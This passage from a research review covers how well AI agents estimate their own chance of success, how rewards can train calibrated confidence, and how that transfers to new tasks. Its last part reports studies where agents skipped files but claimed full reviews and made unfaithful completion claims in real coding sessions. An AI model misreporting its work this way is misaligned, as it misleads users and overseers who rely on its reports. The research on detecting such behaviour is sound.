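Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for estimates before the work and measured the true chance of success more directly, by running each task 32 times. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks that agents carry out through shell commands, the results in percent were:

| Model | Mean estimate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
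| GLM-5.2 | 86 | 73 |
| Tmax-9B | 77 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80 | 42 |

The models' estimates differ by only 9 points while their success rates differ by 31, so the weaker models are more overconfident mainly because they fail more often. On one task from a harder benchmark, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Even GLM's estimates had a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite (lower is better), while always giving its average success rate would have scored about 0.20 or better.

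*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single answers. Eleven models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, which would happen if their estimates changed less than the difficulty did. How overconfident models appear in a study therefore depends partly on how hard its tasks are.

*rTaste* (2026) provides some evidence that some of the newest models are underconfident. Agents designed small research experiments and estimated the probability that specified events would occur in them. On average, GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were too high, while those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. But the agents were predicting research findings, not whether they would do their own work correctly. Their predictions were also no better than those of an outside model that read only a description of the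 plans.

### Where self-estimates rank tasks well

An agent's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better when the agent answers research questions by searching the web. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer questions from three benchmarks and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the final step, far above anything in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, but it was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way.

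The early estimates had little value because they often concerned lines of search that the agent later dropped. In one task, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches. The fourth search, which combined the main clues, led it to a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 95% as it checked the details. On BrowseComp, the benchmark this question comes from, the agent changed direction in this way at least once in 87% of attempts. Li and colleagues found that an agent did better by finishing and then using its final confidence to decide whether to start again than by intervening partway.

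The final estimates may work well here because the question includes facts the agent can check its answer against. Once the agent has a name, it can check whether that person was a headmaster and an ambassador. A bug report, by contrast, often leaves out some of what the hidden tests require. Consistent with this explanation, the average final AUROC was 0.89 on BrowseComp but 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions whose answers are often harder to confirm by searching.

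Results for other tasks lie in between or lower. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that confidence stated after the work had an average AUROC of 0.72 on AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.57 for such confidence on SWE-bench Verified. The studies used different models and prompts, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

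An agent's estimates can rank problems usefully even when they are badly calibrated. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a model's estimates for 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The average estimate was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). The AUROC was 0.714. Attempting only the 26 problems with estimates of at least 70% would have produced six of the nine solutions for about 30% of the effort, if every problem took the same effort. With only nine successes, however, the AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.91.

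### Ranking attempts at the same task

Most of these AUROC values compare attempts at different tasks, so they partly reflect differences in difficulty. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that used only fixed properties of the task reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. Such a predictor could help someone decide which tasks to give the agent, but not which of several patches for the same bug to submit.

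The length of an attempt can mislead in a similar way. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured an untrained 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks in ALFWorld. When only attempts at the same task were compared, the AUROC of the model's confidence was 0.68 over the first few steps and 0.76 over all steps. Failed attempts differ in length from successful ones, so a rule that only counts steps can match or beat the model's confidence over a whole attempt. The 0.68 is therefore the better measure of what the confidence adds.

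Cole and colleagues had each model make eight attempts at every engineering task, then tested ways to choose among the finished attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest predicted score achieved 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given over a random pick, while picking the one with the best score on the visible cases achieved 50%. Although the predictions were 21 points too high on average, they could still help an agent decide which version to submit.

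In a similar test by Suvarna and colleagues, models scored 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and picked the one they rated highest. On TBLite, a random pick succeeded 42.0% of the time, Qwen's own pick 54.2% and GLM-5.2's pick 64.6%. A perfect choice would have reached 85.0%. On a harder task, registering a machine-learning model, only one of Qwen's 32 attempts was right. Qwen judged 31 of the 32 successful, while GLM-5.2 picked the one that worked.

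## Training the estimate and carrying it to new kinds of task

Models that haven't been trained to estimate their chance of success mostly give estimates that are too high. A correction formula can fix the average estimate but not how the estimates rank tasks. A developer who can change the model's weights can also reward accurate estimates during reinforcement learning, but some plausible rewards teach the model to misreport its chance of success.

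### A reward that favours the true probability

Let c be the probability the model states, and let Y be 1 if the work succeeds and 0 if it fails. Consider the reward

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

which is 1 minus the Brier score for a single task. If the true chance of success is p, the model earns 1 − (c − 1)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. The average is

p · [1 − (c − 1)²] + (1 − p) · [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

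Changing c doesn't affect the middle term. The last term is zero when c = p and negative otherwise, so the expected score is highest when the model reports the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

For example, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, but its estimates after the work averaged 73%. On a task with a 35% chance of success, stating 73% earns 0.628 on average, stating 35% earns 0.773, and stating 0% earns 0.65.

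A reward of 1 − |c − Y| would instead teach the model to round every estimate to 0% or 100%. On the same task, stating 35% earns 0.545 on average, while stating 0% earns 0.65.

### RLCR: rewarding single answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train a model that answers questions. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer and a confidence c, and earns

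reward = Y − (c − Y)²

The first Y is there to stop the model from giving wrong answers on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right is penalized 0.24 on average even if its stated confidence is perfect, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets no penalty. With the extra Y, a well-calibrated answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p², which is 0.36 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

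This doesn't work with every proper rule. The logarithmic rule's penalty is −log(c) for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is also lowest on average when c is the true probability. But the penalty has no upper limit, and at p = 0.6, reporting c = 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. An agent that deliberately fails and reports c = 0 scores higher, with a reward of 0.

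Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Ordinary training gave 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy.

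The RLCR model also writes a short analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, but its better calibration comes mainly from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

An agent needs an estimate while it works, but single steps are hard to label right or wrong because most tasks allow several routes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara, describes a training method that doesn't need these labels. At every step, the agent writes an action and the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, and each probability is scored against the final outcome. If the agent states 60%, 40% and 20% during an attempt that fails, the estimates score 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96.

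Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recordings of attempts it had made before this training. The model saw the history up to some step and wrote the next action and a confidence. Half of the reward was for matching the recorded action, and the rest was for writing the confidence in the right format and for its Brier score. Hathidara trained a separate model for each of three environments, ALFWorld, WebShop and the text adventure games of TextWorld. The table gives each signal's AUROC over all steps.

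| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Untrained confidence, after removing the effect of step and length | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Trained confidence, after removing the effect of step and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

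After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But in two of the three environments, a predictor using only the step number and output length ranked steps better than the trained confidence did.

That predictor works because failed attempts last longer. In the later live runs on ALFWorld, the untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of attempts, yet only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful ones. Failed attempts must therefore have been about four times as long on average, so an agent that is still working at step 20 has probably failed. Removing the effect of step number and length leaves a smaller gain, though still a clear one. (The WebShop figures rest on about 20 successful steps, so they are rough.)

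Some of the improvement also comes from the model learning to state a confidence at all. The untrained model often left it out, and the analysis counts a missing confidence as 50%. On the steps where the untrained model did state one, its AUROC was 0.610 on ALFWorld and 0.619 on TextWorld, closer to the results after training.

A developer who can read the model's internal probabilities may not need the training. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and it is low when one word is much more likely than the others. The untrained model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.741 on ALFWorld, 0.667 on TextWorld and 0.806 on WebShop. After removing the effect of step and length, it scored higher than the trained confidence on ALFWorld (0.707 against 0.626), about the same on WebShop and lower on TextWorld. But many commercial models don't expose these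 probabilities, and the entropy became much less informative once the model had been trained.

Hathidara also compared six calibration rewards on WebShop. Their AUROC values ranged from 0.820 to 0.882, with overlapping intervals, while training without a calibration reward reached only 0.559. Even 1 − |c − Y|, which is not a proper scoring rule, reached 0.839. AUROC ignores how extreme the probabilities are, so this result doesn't refute the argument for proper rules.

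### How much of the calibration is the base rate

The second experiment trained the agent on its own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks. In each of 120 rounds, it attempted four tasks six times each. The estimates were scored against the outcomes of the six attempts at each task, and training favoured steps with a better outcome or a better estimate than the average for that task.

Four versions of the calibration reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. A control that rewarded only the correct format left it at 0.43. The calibration reward didn't lower the agent's success rate, which stayed at 19% to 20%.

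Most of this change came from learning that success is rare. The average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Always stating 5.7%, the success rate across all steps, would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so some were no better than that constant. The first three steps are more informative because long failures don't contribute more of them than short successes do. On those steps, a constant forecast of the 20% success rate would score about 0.16, while the untrained agent scored 0.229 and the trained ones scored 0.137 to 0.157. Training added some information beyond the base rate, but not much.

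None of the four versions used the plain reward from the start of this section. The simplest added a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 50%, to keep the estimates away from 0% and 100%. With this bonus, an agent whose chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by reporting (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p. For a 5.7% chance of success, that is 18%. The trained agent stated 16% on average. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities should probably leave the bonus out.

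### Difficulty, position and foresight

A high AUROC over all steps could mean that the agent recognises easy tasks, that its confidence falls as an attempt gets longer, or that it can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Hathidara separates these explanations by restricting which steps the AUROC compares.

| Steps compared | What can raise the AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Difficulty, position and foresight |
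| The same, with each task's average confidence in place of the step's own | Difficulty |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Position and foresight |
| The same, at the same step number | Foresight |

Suppose the agent tries six times to put a clean mug on a desk, succeeds twice, and was more confident in those two attempts. Task difficulty can't explain the higher confidence, because it was the same in all six attempts. If we also compare confidence only at the same step, such as step 4, the agent's position in the attempt can't explain it either. Any remaining difference is foresight about the particular attempt.

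On ALFWorld, the agent learned to recognise difficult tasks earlier. Before training, in a test where it always chose its most likely output, it gave a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. It began to rank tasks only after feedback from the environment. Training raised the AUROC at the first step, before any feedback, from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790.

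Training did not detectably improve foresight. When the analysis compared only attempts at the same task, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. Hathidara had chosen this as the main test in advance, and none of the four versions passed it. Only 15 to 20 tasks per version had both a success and a failure, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

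This limits how the trained confidence can be used. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% led to success before training and 56% to 66% did afterwards. But if the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, it would succeed 36.2% of the time without training and 34.9% to 36.2% with it. The agent could use the trained confidence to hand a hard task to a person straight away. Training adds little if the agent can wait three steps, and it doesn't help the agent choose which of six attempts to keep.

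In TextWorld, comparisons between attempts at the same task did improve, by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three. But a control trained only to write its confidence in the right format did at least as well over the first three steps, so the calibration reward may have contributed nothing there. On ALFWorld, a larger 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.697 to 0.729 over all comparisons, but this could be due to chance.

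### Learning to judge progress

An agent can also learn to estimate how much of a task it has done. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) began by only asking for this estimate before each action in WebShop. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the agent estimated 80% progress because it mistook an available colour for one it had already selected.

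They then showed each model examples of finished attempts, with progress estimates that the same model had made for every step after learning the outcome. The success rate rose to 59.6% for DeepSeek and 47.3% for GPT-5.1. Examples with random percentages and made-up reasons gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so more than half of GPT-5.1's gain came from seeing examples, regardless of whether the estimates in them were meaningful.

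Their training method, RePro, makes hindsight part of the reward. The agent states its progress as it works. After the attempt, it learns whether it succeeded and estimates the progress at each step again. Training rewards three things in addition to success:

- steps after which the hindsight estimate rises
- estimates during the work that agree with the later ones
- a first estimate near 0%, and a last one near 100% if the attempt succeeded

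The agent first practises on successful attempts that DeepSeek-V4 has annotated in this way.

The table gives average success rates in percent near the end of training. All three methods ask the agent to estimate its progress, and the method in the middle column adds only a penalty for badly formatted estimates.

| Model and task | Success reward only | With format penalty | RePro |
|---|---|---|---|
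| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 67.2 | 63.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WebShop | 68.2 | 71.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 74.7 | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 78.5 | 88.1 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 91.4 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 74.1 | 79.2 | 81.6 |

The gains on WebShop are convincing, and they held up over three training runs for the two smaller models. For the 7B model on ALFWorld, the format penalty alone did just as well.

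It is much less clear that the agent learned to judge its progress while working. Ma and colleagues report that, for the 7B model on WebShop, RePro's estimates were 19 points higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, while the baseline's were no higher in successful attempts. But the RePro figures are hindsight estimates, which the agent makes after learning the outcome, so it can easily mark down the steps of an attempt it knows failed. A fair comparison would use estimates made during the work, because only those can help an agent decide whether to stop.

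### Why a good estimate may not carry over

Both kinds of training need official scores, and so do correction formulas such as Platt scaling. Developers can get these scores from benchmarks, which come with graders, but the estimate is most useful on tasks that have no grader. Feedback from real use only partly makes up for the missing scores. For example, if patches with high estimates skip human review, nobody learns which of them were wrong, and the graded record contains mainly patches with low estimates.

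The base rate of success may also differ on the new tasks. Suppose a developer fits a correction on tasks like those in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, and it lowers an average estimate of 73% to 35%. If the agent then moves to easier tasks, where it still estimates 73% but succeeds 75% of the time, the corrected estimate is 40 points too low. An agent that hands over any task with less than an even chance of success would hand over all of these tasks, although it could complete three quarters of them. Conversely, a correction fitted on the easier tasks would leave the 73% almost unchanged, which would be about 40 points too high on the harder ones.

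The stated estimate would probably rise a little on easier tasks, which would reduce the error. But Suvarna and colleagues found that models' estimates varied much less than their success rates.

There is a standard repair if only the base rate has changed, meaning that estimates for successes look the same on the old and new tasks, and estimates for failures do too:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

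Raising the base rate from 35% to 75% multiplies the odds of success by 5.57, so a corrected estimate of 35% becomes 75%, one of 20% becomes 58%, and one of 50% becomes 85%. The developer needs to know the new base rate, but a small sample is enough to catch an error this large. A person could grade 50 of the new tasks in much less time than grading them all, and this would give the success rate to within about 12 percentage points.

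The base rate often shifts widely. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 25% of AppWorld tasks, 31% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 83% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 80% of the same AppWorld tasks. Further training of the same model can change the rate just as much. Hathidara's Qwen2.5-7B agent solved about 20% of its ALFWorld tasks, while the same model solved 97.5% after RePro. A confidence signal trained on the first agent would be useless for the second, even though the model and the household chores are nominally the same.

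The definition of success can also change. In METR's study, maintainers would have merged far fewer patches than passed the tests, so an estimate calibrated to the tests would overstate the chance that a patch is mergeable. In other fields, grading ranges from exact matching against a stored answer to judgement by another model. Two of the WebShop evaluations in Hathidara's paper count wins differently, so their results can't be compared.

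New tools can change an agent's estimate even when the task stays the same. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that agents became more overconfident with web search and less overconfident when they could run code. They suggest that search results are noisy but still raise the agent's confidence, whereas running code gives a definite result. A correction fitted before the agent got a search tool would then be too weak, even if its estimates still ranked answers as well as those of Li and colleagues' search agents.

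### Tests on unseen tasks

In one direct test of transfer, the RLCR model answered questions from six other datasets after training on HotpotQA. The six cover trivia, mathematics, common sense and science, and the table gives averages over them.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, with a second model trained to judge the answers | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
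| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ranking carried over almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69 on HotpotQA. Calibration carried over only in part. The ECE was 0.21, half the untrained model's error but seven times the 0.03 on HotpotQA. When the model was trained on mathematics instead, its ECE on five unfamiliar sets was 0.25. Damani and colleagues note that the model may still give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

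The ordinarily trained model shows that ECE can mislead when the tasks change. Its ECE was 0.37 on HotpotQA, where it got 37% of the answers wrong, and 0.46 on the other sets, where it got 46% wrong. Any model that states nearly 100% confidence every time will have an ECE close to its error rate, so the rise from 0.37 to 0.46 reflects harder questions much more than a change in the model's confidence.

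Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested transfer for agents that can use tools, though mostly on questions with short answers. They train a separate calibrator without changing the agent. The calibrator is a logistic regression on 48 features of a finished attempt, which describe how sure the model was of each word, how this changed from step to step, and how long the attempt was. The table compares a calibrator trained directly on the target questions with one trained elsewhere and applied unchanged. Its figures are for the version that keeps only the most useful features.

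| Trained on | Applied to | ECE, direct | ECE, transferred | AUROC, direct | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
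| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Seven sets together | GAIA | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.686 | 0.647 |

Transfer worked well between sets of factual questions but failed on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in how the agent reasons and in the form of the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred calibrator ranked attempts exactly as well as the direct one, but its probabilities were off by about 50 points. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the features mean the same thing on both sets but success is far rarer on the new one. The odds formula could correct most of such an error. On GPQA the ranking also got worse, which adjusting for the base rate would not fix.

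The GAIA result is the most encouraging because the general calibrator had a lower ECE than one trained on GAIA, even though its own training data included no GAIA tasks. Calibrators trained on a single kind of question had an ECE of about 0.26 on GAIA, so variety in the training data seems to help. However, the general calibrator's Brier score was 0.245, and giving every task a 50% probability would score 0.25. Its probabilities were about right on average but were of very little use for judging individual tasks.

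The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* needs no training. The agent keeps a record of its graded attempts, with the task, the confidence it stated, the outcome and a short lesson. For a new task, a program finds the 50 most similar attempts with a similar stated confidence and computes the share that succeeded. If the agent said 90% on those 50 tasks and solved 30 of them, the share is 60%. The agent also reads these cases and states its confidence again, and the final estimate is the average of the two numbers.

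A record from another dataset or another model usually worked almost as well as the agent's own, but it failed where the two models made different mistakes. If the record contains nothing similar to a new kind of task, the program still returns 50 attempts, and the estimate drifts towards the agent's general success rate at that level of confidence. That estimate is reasonable if the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones. Otherwise it leads to the same 40-point error as before.

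Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a predictor on a new agent rather than a new kind of task. The predictor, which is separate from the agent, reads the first part of an attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task and ends the attempt once its confidence in success or failure reaches 95%. Cao trained it on some of ten agents, applied it to an agent left out of training, and then adjusted for that agent's actual base rate.

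When the same predictor judged two unseen agents, its calibration errors typically differed by only 2 percentage points for predicted successes and 4 for predicted failures. But two errors persisted through every check. Predictions of success were about 14 points too high for GPT-5 mini, and predictions of failure were about 11 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6. A user who relied on the predictor would therefore abandon some attempts from which Claude would have recovered. The base rate can't explain these errors, because Cao had already adjusted for it.

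All ten agents attempted the same 500 tasks, so the predictor had probably been trained on other agents' attempts at each task. The test therefore covers a new agent on familiar tasks. Cao looked for the same two errors on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, but found no clear replication. The success predictor's confidence was never high enough to end an attempt there, so the question remained open for one of the two errors.

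No experiment here trains an agent's confidence on the outcomes of long tasks in one environment and then measures it in another. In Hathidara's TextWorld experiment, the agent was trained again in TextWorld, so the result shows that the method works in a second environment. It doesn't show that confidence learned in one environment carries over to another, although Hathidara describes the result as transfer.

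### From household games to frontier agents

ALFWorld and WebShop may be poor places to study confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* leaves both out of its main comparison because failure there is easy to see, so models' ordinary confidence already works about as well as it can. Those models were much larger than Qwen2.5-7B, so some of what the small model learned may be what stronger models do without training. On SWE-bench Pro, the ordinary confidence of strong models was close to chance, and the ALFWorld results don't show that training would fix this. A household task ends in a state the agent can observe, but a patch can fail on a requirement the agent never thought of.

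The size of the gains is thus a weak guide to how much frontier agents would improve, but the measurement problems should apply to any agent. A coding agent that keeps working on bugs it can't solve will also have longer failed attempts, so confidence that merely falls with time will seem to predict failure. Anyone who claims to have trained a frontier agent's confidence should compare it with the step number, a constant forecast and other attempts at the same task.

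Running that experiment would be expensive but feasible for a large developer. Hathidara's live training used 2,880 attempts at short text games. If each attempt took up to 15 minutes, as in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment, the same number would take up to 720 hours of agent time, which a developer could spread over many machines. Grading the attempts would be harder than running them, because an agent rewarded for predicting the verdicts of faulty tests would learn to predict the tests' mistakes as well as its own.

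## Completion claims compared with the record of what agents did

An agent usually ends its work with a report to the user, for example that it has fixed the bug and all tests pass. The user often reads little else. Researchers can compare the report with the final state of the environment, the delivered code, or the record of commands and output that the software running the agent can keep. An agent can overclaim by reporting an action it never took, such as reading a file, or a result it never achieved, such as a working program. The record is enough to refute a false claim about an action, but checking a claim about a result may require testing the finished work.

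Some of the evidence comes from developers using agents for their own work. The rest comes from staged tasks, where researchers know the right answer in advance, but error rates may differ in ordinary use.

### File reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a set of five staged review tasks. In one, the agent reads the 221 files of a payments service and decides whether it is ready for release. In another, it checks 240 mathematical proofs. The other three are a security audit, a review of infrastructure settings and a work plan based on 519 documents. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as code that returns full card numbers. They made sure each task's files would fit in the context window of every proprietary model, and the prompt asked the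 agent to report how it had scoped its review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread.

The rule for counting a file as read was lenient. A file counted if the output of any tool the agent used included at least one line that appears in no other file, even if the line only turned up in a search. As a result, in 17.8% of the reviews that counted as complete, the agent had seen less than half of the lines. Agents saw every line in only 19.3% of all runs, so a stricter rule would have raised the share of incomplete reviews further.

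Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged what the agent had told the user in each incomplete run. Its input was the final reply, any saved report and a list of the files the agent had read and those it had not.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
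| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues classed 80.4% of the incomplete runs as misleading, counting both silence and false claims. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 proofs in full after opening one.

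Reports that leave something out are harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had read only 136 of them. For readers who consider such a report merely incomplete, the right figure is 52.8%, not 80.4%.

The researchers collected eight verdicts from the judge for each run. All eight agreed in 91.1% of runs, and most disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or said nothing. The judge is therefore consistent, though it could still make the same mistake each time. The count of unread files doesn't depend on the judge.

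A user can also put only limited trust in a claim of full review on tasks like these. Even if every agent that read all the files claimed a full review, 409 of the 775 claims would be false. A claim would then multiply the odds that the review was complete by only about 1.9, and by less if some agents that completed the review didn't claim it.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses, which depended on whether the agent had seen the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more than those that made false claims, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But an admission lets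 the user have someone check the unread files, which a user who believes a false claim has no reason to do.

Agents sometimes missed a defect in text they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one of the faulty proofs, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. In its reports for these runs, the model also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

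In another experiment, six models had to either work alone or use subagents, which are additional agents that do part of the work and report back. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. Overall, however, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to 30.5%, which is better for the user. The reviews that stayed incomplete may also have been the harder ones, and an agent that delegates the reading may not know which files its subagents skipped.

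These rates should not be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding on purpose, because simpler sets of files did not reliably lead agents to overclaim.

### Reports in real development work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real use of coding agents. They used SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public repositories, logged with the developers' consent.

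To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had one, and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One author compared each report with the session record up to when the report was written, and another checked the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record supported. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. Sampling error alone could shift the 37.2% by about 4.5 percentage points either way.

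An unfaithful claim can still be true, because an agent that announces a working fix without any evidence may turn out to be right. The 37.2% figure excludes claims that couldn't be resolved from the record.

Yang and colleagues used a different sample to find out what kinds of claims go wrong. They started with 1,221 problems that other researchers had labelled as inaccurate self-reports, and kept those where the user challenged the claim and the agent then admitted the error. This left 339 claims they could classify.

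| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing a merge to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It presented a possible cause of silent audio as an established fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It cited a health check of an older version as evidence about a new release |

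(Some claims belong to more than one category.)

The percentages cover only errors that users noticed. A user will quickly notice that a feature reported as finished doesn't work but may never question a wrong explanation, so overstated success could be a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the ones users noticed.

Many of the false claims followed genuine work. In the merge example, 225 tests had passed before the agent pushed to the wrong place. In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up with a stand-in for the program it had to connect to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, although it hadn't tested the plugin with the real program. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

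After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took a median of three user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

The 1,221 labels come from *How coding agents fail their users* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), which analyzed 20,574 real sessions. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes in that study, and Yang and colleagues say this share grew over time. The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers raised, so it can't be compared with the 37.2%, which is a share of reports. The 1,221 labels cover at most 6% of the sessions. The two studies used different criteria, but the gap between 6% and 37.2% suggests that developers let most unfaithful claims pass unchallenged.

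#### Checking a report before delivery

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a report and the preceding record and has it check each claim for the kinds of errors in the table. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. It flagged 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were correct.

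This check needs no official score, so an agent could run it on a draft report before sending it. The results may somewhat overstate how well the detector works, since Yang and colleagues note that their annotations could share errors with it. The check also covers only whether the record supports the report. An agent can truthfully report that all its tests passed even though its code is wrong, as happened with many of the unnoticed mistakes in BOBA-Bench.

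### Reaching a goal and knowing it

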